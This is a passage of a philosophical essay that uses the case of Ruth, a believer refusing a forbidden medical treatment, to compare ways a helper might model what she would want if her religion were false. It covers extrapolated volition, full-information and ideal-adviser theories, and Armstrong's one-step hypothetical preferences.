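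Batson says that the argument has no effect on a committed believer who doesn't accept the facts, but that accepting them may drive her "into even more fervent adherence" to her initial position. The second reaction is odd, but a helper predicting how Ruth will react has to allow for it. Suppose she would find the evidence convincing with probability 0.4, but would give up her religion in only a quarter of those cases. That gives the 0.1 we started with, and leaves a 0.3 chance that she accepts all the facts and still believes, perhaps more firmly than before.

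This was one experiment on 50 girls from one programme, so we can't infer from it how often believers react in this way. It also measured how firmly the girls believed after hearing the evidence, and even a perfect measure of that wouldn't show what they would want if Jesus weren't divine.

One explanation of such reactions is that evidence against a cherished belief threatens a source of self-esteem or identity, so people look harder for faults in that evidence. In *When Beliefs Yield*, Cohen and colleagues give the example of supporters of capital punishment who may hold on to the belief that it deters murder largely because the belief supports their identity as conservatives. Ruth has far more at stake than someone with an opinion about deterrence, and she would be judging the evidence while working out what to say to her mother.

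*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous study of believers whose prophecy failed. They posed as believers to join a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area who said that aliens sent her messages. Martin predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Neither came. Early that morning, she announced a new message that the group had spread so much light that the flood was cancelled. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and sought converts. The book presented this as an example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, which people may relieve by defending the old belief harder.

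*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) disputes most of this, using research notes from Festinger's newly unsealed papers. Kelly shows that the group had been seeking converts for months. In September, a magazine had printed a letter about the prophecy from Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers. Kelly also argues that *When Prophecy Fails* treated similar events differently depending on when they happened. When a man selling cemetery plots called in early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him, and the book counts this as part of a quiet period. When an air force sergeant called on 18 December, after the saucers had first failed to arrive as predicted, Martin lectured him for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as recruiting.

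Kelly finds that the group broke up soon after the prediction failed. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prediction. Kelly also cites studies of a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group whose failed predictions didn't have the effect that the book described.

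Kelly accepts that members kept up the belief for some days, and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas, interviewed in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks this matters more than Kelly allows, because their commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. He doesn't think the study's flaws do much damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance. The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones has also defended the theory, which rests on many other studies.

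Kelly and Gulyas are partly answering different questions. Martin stopped believing in a date but still believed in the aliens. By Kelly's standard, she had abandoned the belief, because only a particular prophecy had failed. But watching her would have revealed almost nothing about how she would live if there were no aliens. Similarly, if a scholar showed Ruth that a promise in scripture rested on a mistranslation, she might stop believing the promise but still believe in God and refuse the treatment. The helper would have meant to tell her that there is no God, but she would have heard only that her scripture contains a mistake.

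### The messenger, the congregation and the order of the arguments

Festinger's papers also show how hard it is to tell people something, or even be present when they find out, without affecting what they do. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he pressed them to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and gave a speech about keeping faith. Riecken then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened and began to write the message cancelling the flood. Kelly concludes that Riecken drove the events that the book presented as evidence. A helper who tells Ruth that her religion is false and then observes her is in a similar position, because Ruth may be reacting to the helper's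 expression.

Laughead said in his speech, "I can't afford to doubt." He had just lost his job at a university health centre for promoting Martin's teachings, and he told Riecken that he had cut every bridge. His remarks show how hard it would be for him to change his mind, but not what he would want if there were no saucers. In that case, he might well have wanted his job back.

Losing her faith would affect Ruth mostly through other people. If she told them, her friends might stop calling, and her mother might cry whenever Ruth visited. Ruth might then stop giving to the congregation because its members had hurt her, and a helper who saw the payments stop could wrongly conclude that she had only ever tithed to please God. If there is no God but she hasn't fallen out with anyone, she may want to support the visits to the sick as much as ever. So the written supposition should specify whether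 her friends are still speaking to her.

The order in which Ruth hears the evidence also matters. Suppose a helper has both pieces of evidence from the last section, the mistranslated word and the letters in which the leaders laugh at their followers. If Ruth hears about the word first, she may decide that her leaders are honest people who made a mistake, and then look for an innocent reading of the letters. If she reads the letters first, the mistranslation may look like another trick. An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion either way, but Ruth might keep tithing in the first case and stop in the second. In Yudkowsky's terms, this adds spread to her predicted reaction. Evaluating avoids this problem because the helper puts all the evidence into the supposition at once instead of presenting arguments to her.

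### Whether to include the grief

Ruth would grieve if she had just lost her belief in God. The helper modelling her might want to leave out this grief as a distraction, or keep it in because someone who could lose that belief without minding would be a different person.

The grief makes Ruth's life worse for a time, and it also affects how she chooses. The first effect can simply be subtracted from the value of each option. Suppose the grief amounts to 4, spread evenly over two years, and that without the treatment she would die after one year and so avoid half of it. Accepting the treatment is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, and refusing is worth 0 − 2 = −2. The grief would have to exceed 20 before refusing was better. So even if Ruth would be very sad, she has good reason to accept, provided the years afterwards are worth what she now thinks.

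The second effect is the one that could mislead the helper. In the first week, the modelled believer might refuse the treatment because nothing seems worth doing. People often advise the newly widowed not to sell the house for a year because it is a poor time to decide, not because the grief is a mistake.

Ruth's grief is also evidence. If the modelled Ruth misses talking to God in the evening, the real Ruth wanted company and not just protection. If the modelled Ruth feels mostly relief, the real one may have been more afraid than she admitted. A helper who deletes the grief from the model loses this information. It seems better to keep the grief, count it as a harm, and not rely on anything the modelled Ruth says while it is at its worst.

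The helper also has to decide how long to wait. Yudkowsky describes the ideal version of his method as putting new knowledge into a person's mind, having them think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. Ruth could give a different answer at each stage. Straight after the insertion, she might want nothing. After a year of thinking, she might want the treatment, a smaller tithe and some way of singing with other people. If she is forty now, the modelled Ruth would be ninety after fifty years. She might have remarried, moved to the coast and taken up politics, and her views on tithing would depend as much on those chance events as on anything about Ruth today. Yudkowsky expects that many fine details of a person would just add spread, meaning unpredictability, to the result.

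Another problem is that a Ruth who refuses the treatment dies within the year. The model has to survive to finish thinking, so the helper must either cure it without asking or stop its illness from progressing. Stopping the illness is better, because the helper wants to know whether Ruth would choose the treatment, and a model that has already had it may feel grateful for it.

No single date will suit all her wishes. Her view of the treatment may settle in a month, once she starts thinking about her children again, while she might need ten years to find out how she wants to spend Sundays. The helper could use the model to predict each wish at several dates and look for a period when it stays the same. If the model predicts that she would want the treatment at three months, one year and five years, the exact date hardly matters. If the prediction keeps changing, the helper should report that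 rather than pick the date with the most convenient answer.

Evaluating avoids the question of dates because it uses the wishes Ruth has now. But it can't reveal anything she would come to want only by living without God for a while.

### A wish not to be told

Ruth may also have a wish about whether she learns the truth. She might say, "If I'm wrong, let me die without finding out." This is a coherent wish about a world in which her religion is false. Inserting is badly suited to studying it, because the model then represents Ruth after she has found out. If the model is asked whether she is glad to know, its answer reflects the view of someone who has already suffered from finding out and may feel that she has to make the best of it.

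Evaluating can compare knowing with not knowing. Suppose that the religion is false, and that hearing the helper attack her faith would cost Ruth 1 if she didn't believe the news. The possible results of telling her are:

- She believes the news and accepts the treatment, with probability 0.08 and value 6.
- She believes it and refuses, with probability 0.02 and value −2.
- She doesn't believe it and refuses, with probability 0.9 and value −1.

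The expected value of telling her is 0.08 × 6 + 0.02 × (−2) + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.46. If nobody tells her, she refuses the treatment and the value is 0. So even if her religion is false and the treatment would be good for her, her wishes count slightly against telling her, because it would probably upset her and change nothing. If the minister who had lost his faith told her, and she believed him with probability 0.5, the expected value would be 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.7, and her wishes would favour telling her. If she were eighty-five and no treatment could help, the news could only cause her grief.

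These sums leave out any wish to know the truth for its own sake. Some believers would want to know even on their deathbeds, and Ruth's wish for her children to believe what is true suggests she might be one of them. The helper would have to add a value for knowing the truth.

We can't easily learn what she would want by asking her. If she says that she wouldn't want anyone to tell her, she may be thinking about the case in which her religion is true. In that case, if she lost her faith she could also lose the 100 that she expects from obedience, so she has an excellent reason to avoid anything that might weaken it. Her answer then reflects her confidence in her religion, and we learn little from it about what she would prefer if her religion were false.

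If the helper asks Ruth whether she would want to know that her religion was false, she may also take the question as a claim that it is. In the same way, a wife whose friend asks, "Would you want to know if your husband were having an affair?" will think that he is having one. The helper could avoid this by routinely asking everybody the same question, before there is any news to give. Or the helper could ask Ruth about a dying member of the sect across the river, whose religion she already thinks false, and whether she would want somebody to tell him so. If she would rather sit with him and talk about his grandchildren, the helper has learned something about what she might want for herself.

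### When the model might be a person

Predicting and inserting both seem kinder than telling, since Ruth never hears the news, though that may depend on how detailed the model is. Someone asked Yudkowsky what would happen if modelling people required simulations so detailed that they were people themselves. In that case, the helper would spare Ruth the loss of God by creating a second Ruth, who would grieve that loss for as long as the helper needed before the helper switched her off.

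Yudkowsky answered that he can imagine other people, at least roughly, without creating new people in his head. Ruth's sister does this when she wonders what Ruth would say. He thought a rough model might be enough to predict what humankind as a whole would broadly agree on, since statistical predictions can be more reliable for a whole population than for one person. He accepted that forbidding conscious simulations might limit how accurately anyone could predict an individual. This is a worse problem for Ruth's helper, who wants to predict only Ruth.

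He was more worried that the rule might introduce a systematic bias, or stop the extrapolation from starting at all. It might also prevent a model from predicting people's decisions about particular moral questions, including which simulations are conscious. He had no solution and wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

The bias could affect Ruth's case. If grief is hard to model without creating something that grieves, a helper who keeps the model safely unconscious may get the grief wrong. The model might calmly ask for the treatment on the first day, and the helper couldn't tell whether Ruth would be calm too or whether the model had left out the part of her that wouldn't be. A more detailed model might settle this, but it could also grieve, which is the harm the helper was trying to avoid.

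Evaluating needs much less detail. To find that Ruth's present wishes favour the treatment if there is no God, the helper has to know that she wants to see her children grow up and that she refuses only because of the command. She could tell the helper both things, without anyone, real or simulated, having to lose their faith. The helper would be tempted to build a detailed model only for wishes she has never had to form, such as how she would spend her Sundays.

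## Full-information and ideal-adviser accounts

Philosophers imagined correcting people's desires long before anyone thought of modelling a person on a computer. They wanted to explain what makes something good for a person, and many tried to do so in terms of her desires. But people often want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. People may also not want something they would love, such as pineapple, because they have never tasted it.

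A full-information account deals with both cases by identifying a person's good with what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. On Mill's test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being. LessWrong's entry on Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition lists the ideal-adviser theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among its closest antecedents.

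The relevant facts include whether there is a God, so if Ruth's religion is true, a fully informed Ruth would still be a believer. To find out what she would want if it were false, a helper has to change these theories by giving the fully informed Ruth the facts of a world in which there is no God, death is the end and the treatment would probably save her.

### Foreseeing and rehearsing

Henry Sidgwick, whose *Methods of Ethics* first came out in 1874, considered defining a person's good as what he would want now if he foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and could imagine them adequately. Sobel quotes his demand for a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". So Ruth has to know that she would miss her children's weddings and also feel now something of what it would be like to be there.

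If Ruth had such a forecast of a godless world, she would foresee that treatment meant some unpleasant weeks in hospital followed by decades with her children, and that refusing it meant a short illness and then nothing. She would presumably want the treatment. Her hope of praising God is harder to test. Sidgwick's test of whether something is desirable requires the person to judge that she can attain it and to forecast what attaining it would be like. To take the test supposing her religion is false, Ruth would have to believe that she could reach heaven while knowing that there isn't one.

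Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned the forecast into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Velleman (1988) describes in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. A person starts with the scientific claims accepted in her day, any other facts that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. She then repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of this information that could affect her desires. The reflection is "value-free", so nobody may sway her with praise, blame or an appeal to authority. Brandt held that it is rational for her to desire whatever she would desire after this process, and he proposed that "good" should mean what it is rational to desire.

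Brandt thought that people acquire many desires by conditioning and can lose some of them by facing the facts often enough. Suppose Ruth learned her horror of the treatment at age four, from the look on her mother's face. Each time she feels it, she pictures the founders inventing the ban and the surgeon's patients going home. The horror may fade, much as a fear of dogs can fade in someone who keeps meeting friendly ones. But if no amount of rehearsal shifts it, Brandt has to count it as rational. Her longing to praise God would also be rational if it survived this process, even though nothing could satisfy it.

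The procedure also includes the information that there is no God only if the science of Ruth's day or public evidence has established it. Otherwise, the helper has to add it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects to restricting the information this way because it makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. If the treatment slowly damages the heart, it is already bad for Ruth's heart, even if doctors won't discover this for thirty years.

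### What a Ruth who knows everything would want for Ruth

Ruth is ill and knows little about medicine, so she might benefit a great deal from a second opinion. If she knew everything, she would have no use for guidance, and she wouldn't want a second opinion because she would already know what the second doctor would say. So if her good is simply what she would want for herself with full information, a second opinion isn't good for her.

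Robert Shope described this type of mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). The mistake is to explain a fact by what would happen if a certain condition held, while overlooking that meeting the condition could change that fact. It is like trying to find out how dark a room is by switching on the light. In Ruth's case, the theory is meant to explain what is good for a woman who lacks information, but it is based on a situation in which she has it.

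Railton's 1986 version avoids this by making the informed person an adviser. In *Moral Realism*, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for milk, which would remind him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows all about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to be in Lonnie's place. The answer is clear fluids, whatever Lonnie-Plus would like to drink himself.

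Smith later used a case from the philosopher Gary Watson to make the same point, that good advice can be quite different from an example to follow. A squash player has just lost humiliatingly and feels like hitting his opponent in the face with the racket. A perfectly calm and rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player got that close, he might well hit his opponent, so the rational version would advise him to leave the court at once.

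The two accounts can also differ in Ruth's case. An informed Ruth, choosing for herself in a godless world, would want the treatment. But the adviser is choosing for the actual Ruth, who still believes, and whose guilt, on our earlier numbers, would make accepting worse than refusing. The adviser would therefore want her to refuse, even though no God ever forbade the treatment.

That conclusion depends on which options the adviser may consider. If Ruth's minister told her that God had lifted the ban, she could have the treatment without the guilt. Setting aside any value Ruth places on not being deceived, the adviser might prefer this to every other option. That preference doesn't settle whether the minister may lie to her. But a helper who consults the adviser has to specify which options the adviser can recommend, and whether they include changing Ruth's beliefs.

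The adviser also distinguishes having a wish from having it fulfilled. An informed Ruth wouldn't hope to praise God for ever, since she would know that she can't. She might still want the actual Ruth to go on hoping, because the hope comforts her and, if death is the end, she will never discover that it was empty. But if the hope keeps her from the treatment, the adviser has a reason to want it gone.

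Moving to advice leaves open what the adviser is like. She has to care about Ruth for Ruth's sake, or she might want Ruth's savings to go to some cause that only an omniscient person could appreciate. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) describes a worse possibility, that the adviser might see Ruth's limited life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and wish her dead. Railton's adviser imagines being put in the actual person's place, which gives her a reason to take that person's comforts seriously, but she might still rather die than be so ignorant again.

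### Wanting to want, and agreeing with everyone else

Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, debated a wider family of theories, on which something is valuable if people would have a favourable attitude to it under suitable conditions. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his contribution, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He lists the questions this definition leaves open, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

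Lewis says that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when the person imagines the thing as fully as possible. Lewis uses "we" to mean the speaker and others with the same dispositions, so people with different dispositions could have different values.

Ruth may already want the treatment the way a reluctant smoker wants a cigarette, as a temptation she would be glad to be rid of. To apply Lewis's test on the assumption that there is no God, she imagines as fully as she can the years she would gain and what it would be like to die with no God to obey. If she would then be content to want the treatment, it is a value for her. Smith objected in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a theory that bases reasons on desires has no grounds for favoring a desire about desires over a stronger desire. If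 Ruth craves life and is ashamed of the craving, it isn't obvious that the shame should override the craving.

On Lewis's theory, praising God in heaven can be one of Ruth's values even if there is no God. She can imagine it, just as someone can imagine a city that nobody ever built. If she would still want to want it, then she values it, although a godless world doesn't contain it. For a helper, this seems more accurate than treating her hope as a mistake, because she would be wrong to expect heaven but not necessarily wrong about how good it would be.

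Smith was instead trying to explain how moral judgements can both be beliefs and move people to act, as they seem to. Being moved requires a desire, and beliefs and desires are separate things that needn't go together. He proposes that to judge we have a reason to do something is to believe we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. For Smith, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes making her desires fit together.

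Smith adds that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given circumstances. To apply this to Ruth, we have to imagine fully rational versions of her, her sister, her atheist brother and everyone else, and ask what they would all want for someone in her position. They might well agree on the treatment, but they are less likely to agree on whether a dying woman should keep a comforting but false hope. If they disagreed, then on Smith's account neither side would be right about what she has reason to do.

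Rational people can agree about reasons and still choose differently, because Smith counts a person's preferences among her circumstances. They can agree, for example, that someone who likes wine has a reason to go to the wine bar and that someone who likes beer doesn't. The helper therefore has to decide whether Ruth's love of ritual is like a taste for wine or is something for the rational agents to judge. Smith's theory is also about reasons in general, and Ruth might have good reason to do something that is bad for her, such as giving up an evening's sleep to sit with a neighbour.

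### Whether one mind can compare the lives

Sobel's 1994 paper attacks the idea that the adviser could have all the information she needs. Reports about a possible life would leave out some of what it is like to live it, and later philosophers have written about transformative experiences, which nobody can appreciate beforehand. So perhaps she would have to live each life herself.

If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier ones distort her experience of the later ones. She can't experience a kiss as her first if she remembers kissing someone in an earlier life. Sobel also considers an Amish person who doesn't know what else the world has to offer. Someone who remembers a hundred other lives can't find out what that is like. Ruth's life may be similar. Part of the peace she feels on a Sunday may come from never having seriously considered spending it any other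 way, and the adviser could visit the same chapel every week for fifty years without feeling that part.

The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Then she might rank the lives differently depending on when she was asked, and the theory provides no way to decide which ranking to trust. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's conclusion that the limits the theory removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering character. To appreciate a life from the inside, a person may need traits that would stop her from appreciating another. For example, she would need reverence to appreciate Ruth's chapel as Ruth does, but might need to have very little of it to be a great satirist.

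This is a good argument against a perfect ranking of every possible life, but a much weaker one against a judgement about the treatment. Accepting beats refusing by 10 in the godless world, so an adviser who misjudged each option by as much as 4 would still get the order right. We make such comparisons all the time without living both lives. We can also demand less of the adviser. In a later article, Sobel points out that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and that Lewis required accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

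The argument is stronger against a helper who claims to know whether Ruth would have been better off growing up without religion. Her life with religion and her life without it would differ in nearly everything, including what she found funny, so a small error about each life could easily reverse the judgment of which was better.

Velleman objects to Brandt that different representations of the same fact can affect a person's desires differently, so there may be no single answer to what she would want after representing it vividly. A doctor can tell Ruth that the treatment works for eighty patients in a hundred or that it fails for twenty. She can read the word "incision" or watch a film of an incision. If she watches the film enough times, she might refuse the treatment whether or not God exists.

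A defender of the theory can judge each presentation by the purpose of the information. If Ruth is trying to find out what her life would be like, ten minutes of surgery shouldn't occupy more of her attention than thirty years with her children, which is a reason to distrust the film. This test won't identify one correct presentation, but the helper can try several fair ones. If Ruth would want the treatment after all of them, the choice between them doesn't matter. If she would want to keep tithing after reading the congregation's accounts but not after meeting its treasurer, the helper should report both results.

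### Why Ruth should listen to her adviser

In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) explains that on these accounts "What is good for me?" means "What would my fully informed self have me pursue?" Rosati asks why the answer should matter to the person who has to act on it. Gaining information can change someone's character, so by the time the adviser knows everything, she may care about things that the actual person doesn't care about. Murphy compares this objection with an old complaint about John Rawls's theory of justice, that decisions made by imaginary people behind a veil of ignorance don't bind real ones.

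Defenders of desire-based theories can't easily dismiss this, since their theories were attractive because of the connection with the actual person. Loeb asks why anyone would take an interest in her own good if it need have nothing to do with what moves her. Someone might answer that people have a general desire for their own good, whatever it is. Loeb replies that this doesn't solve the problem, because we can then ask why they would have that desire.

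Ruth has a special reason to distrust her adviser, who has lost the faith that Ruth may pray every night to keep. The helper sees the adviser as Ruth with her mistakes removed, but Ruth sees the loss of faith as a terrible new mistake. She would not take advice from an unbelieving version of herself, just as a man who had given up drinking would not take advice from himself when drunk.

Ruth's distrust makes sense given her beliefs, because if her religion is true, the unbelieving adviser is wrong about the most important thing there is. But the helper is asking about the case where the adviser is right. Rosati later proposed that an adviser's verdict counts only if the actual person, when calm and thinking normally, would care about what she would want in the adviser's position. Ruth could pass or fail that test when she supposes her religion is false. She might say, "If I'm wrong and she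 knows it, then I suppose I'd want to hear what she thinks about the children." Or she might say that a woman who could live without God isn't her in any sense that matters.

Ruth's ideals partly determine how much of her the adviser must retain to still count as Ruth. Rosati objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that personal ideals are among those motives. If Ruth is short-tempered and wishes she were patient, her adviser starts out with both the temper and the wish. This reply works for patience, but it is less comforting if Ruth's ideal is to be a woman of unshakeable faith, because an adviser who knows there is no God already falls short of that ideal.

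Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gave for the claim that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it, and concludes that all five fail. If Sarch is right, Ruth's indifference to the adviser's verdict wouldn't show that the verdict was false. But defenders of full-information theories who relied on this reply would give up much of the reason for basing a person's good on her desires.

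The dispute continues. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) grants that preference satisfaction theories face serious conceptual and practical difficulties, but argues that the versions based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics allow.

### Why correct a desire at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises an objection that would apply even if the adviser knew everything and Ruth trusted her completely. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't be a fault. Similarly, if Ruth's desires make things good for her, then her desire to refuse the treatment makes refusing good for her, and there is no error for better information to correct. Correcting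 her desires makes sense only if they are supposed to detect something that was already good.

Enoch also considered the answer that corrected desires give more believable results. He replied that many theories could give the same results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Otherwise philosophers are adjusting the theory to fit what they already thought. Lewis had pointed out that people trust their desires more when they are well informed. Enoch thought this was because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that information helps them detect real values. He conceded that a theorist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position.

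Leaving every desire uncorrected is hardly an option either. If wanting box A were enough to make it good for Fred, he would have no complaint if it were empty. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) raises the same difficulty for moral opinions. It rejects the view that disapproving of something makes it wrong for the person who disapproves, because then nobody could ever be mistaken and there would be no point in reflecting.

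Sobel replies to Enoch that information lets a person know what she is choosing between. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester lets her cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry for each and varies the order. The tester needn't have a favourite result in mind. The tester does have to get the facts right about what each flavour is like to eat, but the taster's liking still settles which is best for her. Sobel thinks that, similarly, a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really for that thing as it is. He also doubts that philosophers adjusted the theory to get the answers they wanted, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

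This reply fits Ruth's refusal well. She wants to refuse as an act of obedience to God, but in a godless world she would only be dying early because of a rule some people made up long ago. The reply fits her hope of heaven less well, since she may picture heaven accurately and be wrong only about whether it exists. Sobel's argument would then justify telling her that she can't have it, but not concluding that she never really wanted it. The ice-cream test also has a practical limit, because nobody can sample a life of faith and a life without it and keep one from affecting her experience of the other.

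Enoch wasn't satisfied and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have missed that idealisation can serve very different purposes in a theory. He accepts that attitudes need idealising, but not in the way most such theories propose.

Another approach leaves Ruth's basic desires uncorrected. In an example of Williams's, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix petrol with his tonic, thinking it is gin. He shouldn't drink it, and the desire he already has for gin is enough to explain why. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, bases a person's reasons on what she actually wants for its own sake, together with the facts about what would bring it about. If she gets something and is disappointed, that is a sign she never wanted it for its own sake.

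As we found in our earlier evaluation, Ruth's present desires already favour the treatment once we add the facts. On this view, she therefore doesn't need an adviser to tell her what to do about it.

Enoch responds that Hubin has also picked out some desires and ignored others, and so needs to explain why. A fairly good explanation is that Ruth wants to refuse only because she thinks that refusing pleases God, so counting her desire to refuse separately would count her desire to please God twice. The explanation is harder to give when people disagree about which desires matter most. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* starts from the idea that the standard for judging someone's life mustn't be completely alien to her own ends, and Noggle gives more weight to the desires with which a person identifies. Ruth identifies most strongly with her wish to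 do God's will. If the supposition leaves that wish without an object, the desires that remain are the ones she would have said mattered less.

People's actual desires also don't cover every situation. Ruth has never experienced a Sunday without God and has no present wish about how to spend one. A theory that uses only her present desires can't account for the fact that she would love spending it by the sea.

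### What the helper has to write down

Each procedure needs the written supposition, which must state whether the Ruth who has to live with the choice still believes. The table lists what else a modeller must settle before the procedure can produce an answer.

| Account | What a modeller of Ruth has to specify |
|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Which courses are open to her, what follows from each, and how it would feel |
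| Brandt | Which facts she pictures, in what form and how often, and when to conclude that a desire has survived |
| Railton | What the adviser knows, whether she cares about Ruth for Ruth's sake, and which options and beliefs she may change |
| Lewis | What Ruth wants to want, how fully she can imagine each possibility, and who counts as "we" |
| Smith | What full rationality requires, and which of Ruth's preferences count as part of her circumstances |
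| Hubin | Which of her present desires are for things in themselves, how strong they are, and what would satisfy them |

Hubin's row requires the least guesswork about the treatment, because Ruth can say today that she wants to see her children grow up. A helper who wants to know what Ruth would want to do with her Sundays will have to use one of the other rows, and also decide in what order she learns the facts and whom she talks to while learning them.

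## Stepwise, deliberative and collective extrapolation

If Ruth knew everything, she might care about things that mean nothing to her now. A more cautious helper could change as little about her as possible. The helper would present her with one new situation, see how she judges it, and then start again from Ruth as she is today.

### One small question at a time

Armstrong describes a method of this kind in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. It starts from the observation that people have only a few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone busy explaining an idea isn't thinking about their taste in music, but could describe it if asked. Armstrong uses "hypothetical" to mean any short event that would bring a preference to mind, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. The person only has to picture the situation and judge one version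 of it better than another, and doesn't need to answer.

In a one-step hypothetical, a person considers a question that is new to her, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a tribe of them alive. The questioning has to be brief, and the first of its kind within a short period, perhaps a week, so that it has little chance to change her. Nobody could ask one person many such questions and have each one be the first, so Armstrong wants an AI to estimate her reactions instead. He calls this "a minimum extrapolation" because it doesn't make her any cleverer.

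A helper might consider how Ruth would react to these:

- The hospital rings to say that it has a free bed on Tuesday.
- The treasurer announces that the congregation can't afford to visit the sick any more.
- A cousin who left the faith invites Ruth's children to stay for the summer.

None of these requires her to doubt anything. But if she feels a rush of hope about the bed before she remembers the ban, the helper learns something about how much she wants to live. Her reactions may also conflict. She might welcome her cousin's invitation on Monday and dread it on Sunday evening after a sermon. Armstrong expects such contradictions and thinks the way answers vary with wording and timing is informative.

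A reader asked Armstrong whether these questions reveal preferences or create them, since a person might answer at random and later find reasons to stick to her answer. Armstrong replied that he expected a bit of both, but that later rationalising didn't matter because nobody would actually ask all the questions. A helper who does ask Ruth the questions can't use that defence. Once she has said that she would send the bed back, she may feel bound to keep saying so.

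Learning that there is no God would be a big step for Ruth. Armstrong would give less weight to reactions to extreme situations, and his examples include heaven and hell. He reasons that words get much of their meaning from things that normally go together, and that these stop going together in extreme situations. If a plant were conscious, it might no longer be what we mean by a plant. Ruth, too, may not know what "chapel" or "Sunday" would mean to her without God. Even if she answered with complete confidence, Armstrong would discount her answer, because the discount depends on how unfamiliar the situation is, not on her doubts.

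### Adding up the answers

In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for combining such reactions into a single utility function for one person. It starts from partial preferences, each of which compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Each is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. The method groups similar preferences, extends each one to situations the person hasn't considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Armstrong thinks that preferences are rarely opposed outright, so adding them will usually produce a compromise.

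An answer that looks like one preference may contain several. Armstrong considers whether ten firefighters should have entered the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame to save a relic said to come from the True Cross, given a 10% chance that all ten would die. He is sure the relic isn't genuine, but he values its age, the feelings of the people who revere it and the years of life the firefighters might lose. He decides they should stay out. He would count each of those considerations as a separate preference, but not the final verdict.

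Suppose the helper collects four of Ruth's reactions about the tithe. Positive weights favour giving.

| What Ruth would think | Weight | Weight after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has to visit the sick | +5 | +5 |
| I promised to pay, so I should pay | +2 | +2 |
| The children need winter coats | −3 | −3 |
| If there is no God, I want nothing to do with the place | −8 | −2 |
| Total | −4 | +2 |

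If the helper doesn't discount Ruth's last reaction, she stops giving. If the helper discounts it to a quarter of its weight because the situation is so strange to her, she keeps giving. At half weight, the two sides balance. So the answer depends on the size of the discount, and nothing about Ruth determines that size. The discount also applies to the only one of the four reactions in which she supposes that her religion is false. The others are reliable because they come from ordinary life, in which she still believes in God.

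The helper can partly get around this by asking questions that make the godless chapel less strange. How would Ruth feel about the tithe if the woman in the next pew admitted that she came only for the singing? What if the minister lost his faith but went on organising the visits? These are still small steps, but the helper has to put each question to Ruth as she is today, not as she would be after answering the previous one. Otherwise she could accept fifty small steps and end up somewhere she would never have agreed to go.

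People also have preferences about their preferences, and Armstrong uses these to raise or lower the weights. Ruth wants to care more about God's will and less about her own comfort, so her wish to obey gains weight. This step alone would make her more devout, but Armstrong also removes or qualifies preferences that rest on factual errors. A man who wants to protect trees because he thinks they have thoughts would keep only the wish to protect them if they have thoughts. By the same rule, Ruth keeps the wish to refuse the treatment if God forbids it. This seems a fair description of her, since it keeps everything she cares about and gives her no reason to refuse in a godless world.

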